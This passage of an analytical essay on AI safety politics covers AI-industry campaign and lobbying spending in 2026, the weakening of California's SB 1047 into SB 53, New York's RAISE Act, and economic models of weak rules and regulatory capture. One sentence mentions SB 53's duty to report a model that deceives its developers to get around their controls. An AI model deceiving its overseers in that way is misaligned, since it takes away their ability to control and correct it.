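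R Street's theory is also hard to reconcile with how the rest of the industry spent its money. If safety rules mainly protected the leading companies, their executives and investors should have paid for stricter ones. Instead, OpenAI's president and one of its investors became the largest funders of the campaign for light rules. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) observes that federal requirements could reduce profits by delaying new models.

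### What studies of lobbying have measured

*The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates how lobbying affected the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. The bill passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. Meng and Rode compared companies' share prices with the bill's odds on a prediction market to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose, then matched these estimates with lobbying records. They estimate that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, at an expected cost of about $60 billion in climate damage. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was also more effective per dollar than lobbying by companies that expected to gain.

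Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) finds smaller effects in a much wider sample, all federal energy bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing very little, but the average return on the money spent was over 130% because so much money depends on these bills. If a bill would cost an industry $10 billion, cutting its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 million to that industry.

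*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington over four years and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. On most of the issues, policy did not change. The link is weak partly because rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, and partly because existing law already reflects earlier fights, so the groups that won those fights only need to defend it.

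Money can matter even when it leaves a rule unchanged, because opposing sides' spending can cancel out. In the example, $54 billion of contributions left the standard at 6. A researcher comparing that case with one in which nobody lobbied would find no effect, but either side would have lost badly if it alone had not contributed.

The status quo in AI policy does not fully suit groups that want light rules, because they also need Congress to pass the federal law they want to override state laws.

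### Money in the 2026 elections

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from $29 million to more than $180 million, mostly because sources count different things. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes donations to political committees and the committees' independent expenditures, which are mostly ads for or against a candidate, run without consulting any campaign. Nonprofits can run ads on political issues without naming their donors, and much of that spending does not appear in FEC data.

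Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on political money, counts gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including gifts to nonprofits, in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026) relays a Newsweek count that covers only the groups favouring the industry. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) gives Axios's figure for the other camp, which includes individual donors. Three counts cover both camps and rely on FEC data: one in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), one by CNBC, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, and one by the tracker Tech Influence Watch, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

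| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $29 million | Independent expenditures by groups favouring the industry | Newsweek, in Financial Express |
| $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors, by mid-October | Curi |
| $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| About $78.5 million | Both camps, federal candidates, filings to 20 October | CNBC, in UA.News |
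| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| At least $117 million | The two main networks, partly by their own count | NDTV Profit (sum of two figures) |
| Over $180 million | Gifts to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |

The two totals near $79 million are the best guide to how much AI money went directly into federal races, though CNBC's figures are not quite consistent. CNBC reports that the Leading the Future network spent about $26 million in primaries and $8 million in the general election, while the safety groups spent $32.1 million and $6.9 million. These add up to $73 million, which leaves more than $5 million unexplained.

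Which side is ahead also depends on the date of the count. By 10 April, Transformer had counted $8.15 million from the groups favouring light rules and $3.56 million from the safety groups. By late June, according to Rogelberg, the safety groups had taken the lead, with nearly $28 million to the other side's $22 million.

Leading the Future raised less than its announcements suggested. It announced $140 million in commitments at the start of the cycle. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's FEC filing showed $50.3 million. According to Reuters, Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave a total of $50 million, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. The network spent at least $54 million and had just over $20 million left, which suggests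 it raised around $75 million. The larger figures probably include pledges that donors never paid, such as Brockman's second $25 million.

That $54 million is also well above CNBC's count of $34 million. The difference probably includes state races, late spending and ads about AI policy that name no candidate. Similar spending may explain why Public First's own figure of $63 million exceeds the $39 million that CNBC found for all the safety groups combined.

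Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, Reuters reports. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its gift on elections. The restriction may not change much, since the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money to pay for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

### Lobbying in Washington

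The companies spend far less on federal lobbying than the super PACs spend on elections. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, and about $37 million in total since the start of 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the amounts in the three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million for the quarter. It attributes the gap to different definitions of lobbying, since Nvidia used the one in tax law and the other two used the one in the lobbying law.

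Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. By the end of the third quarter, their totals had reached $5.64 million and $3.75 million. Older technology companies have larger lobbying budgets. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

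The safety groups spent more on the elections than their opponents did. That clearly contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is also doubtful for lobbying, given Anthropic's budget. But nobody can say how much of either company's lobbying was about safety rules, because the totals cover every subject. Anthropic's third-quarter filing also lists children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres.

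These are tiny sums for companies worth close to $1 trillion each. A rule that lowered such a company's value by 1% would cost its owners about $10 billion. If lawmakers traded policy for money as they do in the example, AI companies would surely spend more. Lawmakers may put a high weight on welfare, or the industry may get much of its influence without paying, through its expertise or the threat of spending against a candidate.

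### The New York 12th district

Leading the Future carried out that threat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district in June 2026. The group spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and Rogelberg puts the total from all the safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

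Bores's loss does not clearly show that the threat is real, because Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores's side outspent Leading the Future by about two to one, so money alone did not defeat him. After winning, Lasher promised to pursue the same kind of AI rules as Bores.

Leading the Future may have cared less about winning the seat than about influencing other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. Legislators who write an AI law without the industry's agreement can expect a well-funded opponent. Public First wants those legislators to expect help as well.

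The signal also reached people Leading the Future had not meant to provoke. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Axios that the group's early fundraising and campaigning led him to start giving to candidates open to regulation. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Stan reports that by then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In the model's terms, the attack on Bores raised α.

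### What the November results show

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates in November and 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, NDTV Profit reported while two races were still undecided. These results are weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sam Geduldig, a Republican lobbyist quoted in The Straits Times' *US midterms*, said that money flows where people think the power is.

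The industry's side lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win Congress. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

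Trackers can make the money look more effective than it was. The one Stan cites, from the Citation Needed project, generally treats a group's goal as achieved if the candidate it supported won or the one it opposed lost. By that measure, Leading the Future succeeded in Manhattan, even though the winner wants similar rules.

A winning candidate may not act as the donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal safeguards. Its network promoted him with an ad saying that he had "fought back against MAGA" (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*), so voters who liked the ad were not telling him what to do about AI.

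The best-known winners Public First backed already agreed with it. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado had both written state AI laws before they ran for Congress. The group's money may have helped them win, but it did not change their views on AI regulation.

Smaller gifts may buy something more dependable, namely access to party leaders. Citation Needed lists $108,887 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Both men hold safe seats, so the donors can't have expected to affect their elections. The gifts make more sense as a way to get meetings with whoever controls the House's agenda, and a few meetings could be enough to win a concession in a bill.

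Election results also cannot show which candidates kept quiet about AI because they feared the same treatment as Bores. Eliosoff said he donated because of this fear.

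## What AI safety laws lost and kept on the way to adoption

Amendments to a bill show political pressure more clearly than elections do, because anyone can compare the wording before and after. The best comparison is in California, where state senator Scott Wiener wrote a strict AI safety bill that failed in 2024 and a milder one that became law in 2025.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The strict bill was SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control. Before using the model for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could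 cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it internally beyond training and testing.

SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to cut them off. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing threshold.

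Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then commissioned a report from experts, which Wiener drew on for SB 53.

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore does nothing about the smaller models that Newsom said worried him. But it requires far less of the companies it covers, so SB 1047 probably failed more because of its strictness than its scope.

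| Instrument | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance | Yes, but the developer chooses the level of detail |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including thefts and failed safeguards | Within 15 days, mostly for events that have already hurt people; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
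| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability | The state could sue for damages, including punitive damages | Civil penalties only |
| Shutdown duties | Developers and cloud companies | None |
| Power to act before harm | Ban on releasing or using a model that poses an unreasonable risk, backed by court orders | No power to stop a release |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

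The change to incident reports is larger than the deadlines alone show, because SB 53 also narrowed the definition of an incident. Under SB 1047, an incident was anything that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or the failure of an important safeguard. SB 53 counts a theft only if it results in death or injury, wording that New York's sponsors later had to accept. If thieves copied a model's weights in March and used them in a deadly attack in November, the developer would have had to tell the state in March under SB 1047, but only in November under SB 53.

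SB 53 does cover one kind of near miss. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Unlike SB 1047, the law also requires large developers to publish a risk summary with each new model and, every three months, to send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

SB 1047 and SB 53 both required a published safety plan, but SB 1047 also required the plan to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" ten topics. Because it also fines a large developer for breaking its own plan, a cautious company lawyer would promise as little as possible.

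The fines are much smaller too. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation if it caused harm or theft or put the public in imminent danger. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue. In the numerical example, a low-cost developer saved $11 billion by cutting its safety level from 6 to 5. A $1 million fine would not stop it, but bad publicity might.

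### Who pressed for the cuts

Legislators weakened SB 1047 before the veto. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the July 2024 version required a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against dangerous models. The final text required "reasonable care" instead, so a developer would only have had to act as a careful company would, rather than show that its plan would work. Anthropic had asked for amendments that summer, and Wiener said in August that the revised bill addressed the company's core concerns.

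Some amendments weakened the bill, but one made outside audits start sooner. In the version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, audits would have started in 2028. The final text moved the start to 2026.

SB 53 lost more, late in the legislative process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists thirteen ways the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The legislature deleted audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. It made developers' assessments of their internal models confidential. It also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, so an outside tester who reports that a developer has hidden a dangerous result has less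 legal protection than an employee who does the same.

The committee names the opponents but does not link any of them to a particular cut. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, those three welcomed the recent changes but still called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

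The report by Newsom's experts gives a rough way to tell political concessions from technical corrections. The experts stressed independent evaluation, so deleting the audits moved the bill away from their advice. They also wanted officials to be able to update the thresholds as technology changed. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but in the final text the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations to the legislature. Each update now needs a new bill, which gives lobbyists another chance to block it.

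On company size, however, some of the bill's opponents were closer to the experts than its supporters were. The experts advised against exempting developers by size because small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build powerful models. The legislature instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that the bill now ignored small developers with dangerous models, while Anthropic praised the exemption. The trade groups may just have wanted their members' smaller rivals to carry the same burden, but their argument was still good. Their complaint also shows that a concession to "the opposition" did not always give the largest companies what they had asked for.

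### New York and Illinois

New York similarly cut back its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. According to a California Assembly committee's comparison with SB 53, the act as first passed required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that takes effect in January 2027 keeps the 72-hour deadline and the published safety plans, but drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also adds an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

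The governor insisted on these changes, but it is less clear who persuaded her. The industry wanted uniform rules, which made California's law a convenient model for her, and a concession that California legislators made in September 2025 weakened New York's law three months later. States copy each other's wording, so a company that wins an amendment in one state may benefit in several.

States can also copy stronger rules. Less than a year after California's sponsors had to give up a requirement for outside audits, Illinois made annual independent audits mandatory through SB 315 in July 2026. The audits begin in 2028, two years before California's would have, but the delay still gives opponents time to weaken or postpone the requirement, as happened to Colorado's AI law.

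### Attempts to override the states

Congress could pre-empt all these state laws, and the industry's allies have tried several times to get it to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to pre-empt them.

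The 2026 bills were less sweeping than the moratorium. The bipartisan House draft of June would have blocked state laws for three years in exchange for some federal rules. Neither that draft nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by the November elections. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author now proposes to leave stricter state laws in place. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

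SB 53 answers the complaint that companies face fifty sets of state rules differently. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. Companies would then follow a single procedure, and the standard would not drop. SB 53 also stops California cities from passing new rules on how developers manage catastrophic risks.

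### Which measures get through

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) propose a simple theory that governments adopt AI measures that address a widespread public worry and cost the industry little. The paper mainly tests how well AI systems can forecast the effects of policies, but a small backtest in an appendix checks this theory against decisions already made. They scored eleven real measures on how much the public worried about the problem, according to polls, and on how much the measure would cost the industry.

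| Cost to industry | Public concern (0 to 1) | Measures | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 to 0.85 | 4 | 3 |
| Medium | 0.50 to 0.55 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 0.40 to 0.53 | 5 | 1 |

The three cheap measures that passed dealt with election deepfakes, scam calls using AI voices, and fake intimate images. All three scored at least 0.80 for public concern. The fourth cheap measure, a binding version of companies' voluntary commitments, scored only 0.50 and failed. Only one of the five costly measures passed, a set of transparency rules for general-purpose models, apparently the EU's. Le and colleagues attribute this exception to Europe's stronger regulatory culture.

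Eleven cases are very few, and Le and colleagues coded the costs themselves, when they could already have known which measures had failed. Someone who knows that industry defeated a bill may well rate it as more expensive. They label one failed measure as a licence for frontier models combined with liability. If they meant SB 1047, the label fits badly, because that bill did not require a licence.

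A bigger problem is that none of the eleven measures was both popular and expensive. The backtest therefore cannot separate the effect of public concern from the effect of cost, or show whether worried voters could overcome determined industry opposition. It also counts a measure as a success as soon as it is adopted. One of the six successes was an executive order on AI safety, presumably President Biden's, which his successor revoked in 2025.

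SB 53's history fits the pattern, though the law is not among the eleven. Wiener could make the bill cheaper for the companies, but he had no quick way to make voters care more about catastrophic risks.

In a more speculative exercise, Le and colleagues asked AI models to play politicians, voters and companies. These simulated actors put the chance of adopting a licence requirement for large training runs at 8% in normal times and 82% after an attack on a power grid. The figures are a language model's guesses, but it is plausible that disasters suddenly make strict laws possible. If so, safety advocates have a reason to keep a strong draft ready even when they have no hope of passing it.

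### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety rule can leave a product less safe than no rule at all, though lawmakers who make a rule cheaper to comply with usually assume that a weak one is at least harmless. The paper studies a game between two companies. A general-purpose developer builds a model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product because customers value safety.

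In the simplest version, b₀ is the safety level the developer reaches and b₁ is the final level. The developer spends b₀², the specialist spends (b₁ − b₀)², and the product earns b₁. If the companies split the revenue equally, each gains 0.5 for an extra unit of safety, so each keeps adding safety until the next unit costs 0.5, which happens after 0.25 units. The developer reaches 0.25 and the specialist raises the product's safety to 0.5.

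Now suppose a regulator makes the specialist responsible for reaching a minimum safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now spend nothing on safety and still keep its half of the revenue, because the specialist has to raise safety from zero to 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist stays because it can still make a tiny profit. Without the rule, a specialist who started from zero would have stopped at 0.25, and the developer would have lost too much revenue for doing nothing to be worthwhile.

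| Minimum safety level | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower minimum can reduce safety further. With these numbers, the developer stops investing under any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, and final safety falls to that minimum. Below 0.375, the developer does better by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful minimum like this exists for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share.

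Setting a minimum for the developer as well prevents the problem. If the developer has to reach 0.25, it cannot pass all the work on, and the specialist will voluntarily go to 0.5. Higher minimums for both companies can raise both their profits, as the last row of the table shows. The companies could not reach that result by promises alone. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, and the developer would expect this and invest less. The law solves this commitment problem, which may be one reason some firms ask for regulation.

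The model depends on customers paying for safety. A hospital may pay more for a screening tool that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers will pay extra for an AI model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. If the developer spends nothing on preventing such harms, a weak rule cannot make it spend less.

Laufer and colleagues' result also doesn't count against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both regulate the developers of general-purpose models. It does count against regulating only the uses of AI, which some critics of SB 1047 preferred. But SB 53 hardly sets a minimum safety standard, since each company writes its own plan. The benefits in the last row of the table would require a law that specifies how safe a model must be.

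### Whether to accept a weaker law

Suppose the invented amounts in the numerical example are yearly, and developers would spend nothing on safety without a law. The best single standard, 4, would then bring a net benefit of $24 billion a year on average, and a compromise standard of 2 would bring $18 billion. The compromise keeps three-quarters of the net benefit with half the standard because each unit of safety prevents the same amount of harm and the first units cost the least.

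Suppose safety advocates can have the standard of 2 today, but it would then stay in place for ten years and be worth $180 billion over that time. If they refuse, they get no law at first and later a standard of 4, worth $24 billion a year. Refusing is better only if the stronger law arrives in less than two and a half years, since it takes seven and a half years to produce $180 billion. If the weak law would make a stronger one easier to pass, they have more reason to accept it.

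This arithmetic overstates the value of weak laws because it assumes that half the effort always prevents half the harm. Some safeguards do little until they are nearly complete. For example, a developer that protects its weights against amateurs but not against foreign governments is still exposed to the thieves who could do the most damage.

The record since 2024 mostly favours taking the compromise. After SB 1047 failed, its supporters waited a year and got a weaker law, SB 53. Illinois then showed that a state could also require audits. SB 53 also creates some of what a stronger law would need, including an office that receives incident reports, yearly summaries for lawmakers from 2027, and a channel for whistleblowers. The California Legislature wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may one day require more legislation. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that, without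 a legal duty to disclose, competition could lead developers to cut back the safety programmes they already run.

Some amendments also improved SB 53. The bill treats $1 billion of property damage as a catastrophe, and one amendment clarified that a fall in a company's share price does not count towards that sum. A company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion in value when its shares fall by a tenth of a percent, so without this exclusion a minor but embarrassing cyberattack by an AI model might have counted as a catastrophe. Another amendment protects developers that make a false statement about risk in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Without it, developers would probably have disclosed less for fear of being fined for honest mistakes.

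A weak law can do more harm than good if it blocks better ones. In the example, a federal standard of 2 that overrode a state standard of 4 would reduce annual net benefit by $6 billion in that state, but raise it by $18 billion in a state with no law. Whether a weak federal law does good overall would therefore depend on how many states already had stronger laws or soon would. The pre-emption clause thus matters more than almost any other in a federal bill.

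Whether a modest law leads to a stronger one also depends on what officials learn from it. Because SB 53 mostly counts incidents in which someone has died or suffered harm, California's first yearly reports could be nearly empty even if thieves steal several models. Opponents of further rules could then cite these reports as proof that the industry is safe.

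## Regulatory capture and what it costs to guard against it

Lawmakers rarely examine the evidence gathered under a safety law, so they depend on the agency that carries out the law, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, to tell them what it finds. If an official at the agency found proof that a developer was neglecting a cheap safeguard and kept quiet, the legislature would probably never know.

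### What counts as capture

People use the word "capture" for very different things. Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, is "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that standard, a company that persuades a regulator to correct a mistake has captured it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count something as capture only if industry influenced policymakers and the resulting policy goes against the public interest. A good rule that a company asked for is not capture under their definition.

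In arguments about AI, "regulatory capture" usually refers more narrowly to large companies wanting strict rules to keep out competitors. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that industry would get weak rules or none at all, and only three talked about competition.

Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture suits a discussion of safety-optimal oversight best, but applying it requires someone to decide what the public interest is. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a rule and still disagree about whether it is a case of capture.

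### A legislature, an inspector and a firm

Baron and Myerson's regulator both sets the rules and gathers the information. Tirole split these jobs in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), and Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988). Their model has three tiers: Congress, an agency and a firm. Congress decides what the firm must do and what it receives, but depends on the agency to find out the firm's costs. The agency does not always find proof of these costs. When it does, it can show Congress the proof or pretend to have none, but it cannot forge any.

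The firm knows what the agency has found and can offer it something in return for silence. Only a low-cost firm has a reason to do so, because proof of its low costs would take away its information rent, while a high-cost firm has no such rent to lose.

A favour is usually worth less to the official than it costs the firm, because both risk punishment and a dinner or a job offer is a poor substitute for cash. Congress can therefore outbid the firm by paying the agency a reward for proof. Laffont and Tirole show that Congress does best with a collusion-proof rule of this kind, under which nobody pays a bribe, because it could replace any bribe it tolerated with a cheaper payment of its own.

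The reward has to grow with the firm's rent, which gives Congress a reason to shrink the rent. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress does so by weakening the firm's incentive to cut costs. A fixed-price contract lets a firm keep every dollar it saves, so it tries hard to save, while a cost-plus contract refunds most of what it spends. Congress moves firms that claim high costs closer to cost-plus, which leaves them less to gain from bribery but makes them more wasteful. The version published in 1991 lists first among its results that the response to the threat of capture is to lower the stakes that interest groups have in regulation.

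Capture is hard to measure because its effects include the rules that exist only to prevent it. Tirole called visible collusion the tip of the iceberg because these rules are the larger part. They may place a heavy burden even on a country with no bribery.

### What the inspector is worth

The numerical example illustrates this with invented figures, again in billions of dollars. Safety level s still costs a developer s² or 2s², with equal odds, and prevents harm worth 12s. The example now adds an inspector who finds proof half the time when the developer has low costs and never when it has high costs. It leaves out the inspector's salary.

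Suppose first that the inspector is honest. A quarter of the time, the developer has low costs and the state has proof, so the state sets a standard of 6, pays no rent and gains 36. Another quarter of the time, the developer has low costs but the inspector finds nothing, and the state pays the usual rent of s₂², where s₂ is the standard for a high-cost developer. The rest of the time, the developer really does have high costs. The average net benefit is

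¼ × 36 + ¼(36 − s₂²) + ½(12s₂ − 2s₂²).

Raising s₂ by a unit adds 6 − 2s₂ through the last part and subtracts ½s₂ through the second. These balance when 6 = 2.5s₂, so the standard is 2.4, compared with 2 without an inspector. With an inspector, the state can demand more of high-cost developers because it pays the resulting rent only half as often.

Next, suppose the inspector would take a bribe and keeps a share k of whatever the developer spends on it. Hiding the proof saves the developer s₂², so it can offer the inspector a favour worth up to ks₂². The state has to match that with a reward, and it counts the reward as money lost, just like the rent. The first part of the sum becomes ¼(36 − ks₂²). The balance is now where 6 = (2.5 + ½k)s₂, which gives

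s₂ = 12/(5 + k).

| Inspector | Standard for a high-cost developer | Low-cost developer's rent without proof | Reward for proof | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | – | 24 |
| Honest (k = 0) | 2.4 | 5.76 | 0 | 25.2 |
| Keeps half of a bribe (k = ½) | 2.18 | 4.76 | 2.38 | 24.55 |
| Keeps all of a bribe (k = 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 24 |

When k is 1, the reward equals the rent that the proof saves, so the inspector adds nothing. (Laffont and Tirole's agency can also prove that a firm's costs are high. The firm has no wish to hide that, so their agency stays useful even when bribes lose none of their value.)

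A state that simply trusts a corrupt inspector does worse than one with no inspector. If it set the standard at 2.4 and the developer bribed the inspector every time, the average would be 23.76. The state would be paying a larger rent that it expected to pay only rarely.

Being able to bribe the inspector also hurts the developer. With an honest inspector, a low-cost developer earns 5.76 half the time, or 2.88 on average. When k is ½, it earns only 2.38 on average, because the state guards against bribery by reducing what the developer could gain from it, and no bribe goes through. Developers would be better off with an incorruptible inspector, but each would still try to corrupt the inspector it had.

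Guarding against bribes costs the state money only because it cannot charge the inspector for the post in advance. If k is ½ and the standard stays at 2.4, the reward is 2.88, and the inspector can expect to earn it a quarter of the time. A state that could sell the post for 0.72, or $720 million, would recover the expected cost of the reward and would not have to lower the standard, but no civil servant has that much money. Laffont and Tirole rule out such a sale by assuming that the agency must receive at least its normal income whatever it finds, and that it already knows what it has found when Congress sets the terms. They add that contracts signed earlier would lead to much the same results if the agency and the firm disliked risk.

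A developer is also unlikely to offer an inspector a $2.4 billion bribe. If the most it could offer were a job worth an extra $5 million, the state could match that with a $5 million bonus and leave the standard at 2.4. On these figures, removing one official's temptation is cheap. But a developer can also try to influence the inspector's superiors and the politicians who control the agency's budget, and a bonus for proof does nothing when the inspector has only a strong suspicion.

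Congress can lower the stakes further by refusing to deal with high-cost firms. A low-cost firm then gains nothing by posing as one, so it has no reason to hide its costs. In the example this would not be worthwhile, because the average would drop to 18. But Laffont and Tirole show that excluding high-cost firms becomes more attractive as interest groups get better at influencing the agency.

### Who gains from silence

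Safety advocates in the example have no reason to bribe the inspector, because when the inspector has proof of low costs, the standard is 6 whether or not the state sees the proof. Laffont and Tirole conclude more generally that an agency's power comes from its ability to hide information, so influence over it is worth most to groups that benefit when the legislature is uninformed.

The same reasoning applies to environmentalists. Those who want a factory to install cleaner equipment do better when Congress knows how cheap the equipment is, so they gain nothing from an agency that withholds this information. Those who want the factory to produce less may prefer Congress to believe that production is expensive. The factory's rent depends on Congress believing the same thing, so in that case both opponents want the agency to stay silent. Their pressures add up, whereas contributions from the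 two sides cancelled out in the lobbying model. The better these environmentalists organise, the larger the firm's rent, provided Congress cannot do without the firm.

Some opponents of data centres may be in a similar position, if they mainly want fewer data centres. But the result depends on the assumption that the agency can only hide evidence. If officials could exaggerate a danger and get away with it, safety advocates would also have something to gain from influencing them.

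### Influence without bribes

Laffont and Tirole thought job prospects were a far more pervasive influence on regulators than cash bribes, which they considered uncommon. They quoted a former assistant secretary of defence who warned that officers who were too strict with contractors might be spoiling their chances of a second career. Friendships also matter, as does an agency's wish to avoid trouble, which a company can satisfy by not criticising the agency in public.

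People already move between government and the AI industry it oversees, a pattern known as the revolving door. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Two of their interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Other interviewees did not think the revolving door was a major problem yet. One expected it to reach the scale seen in the defence sector once the rules were in force, because the wording of a single line could decide whether a company survived.

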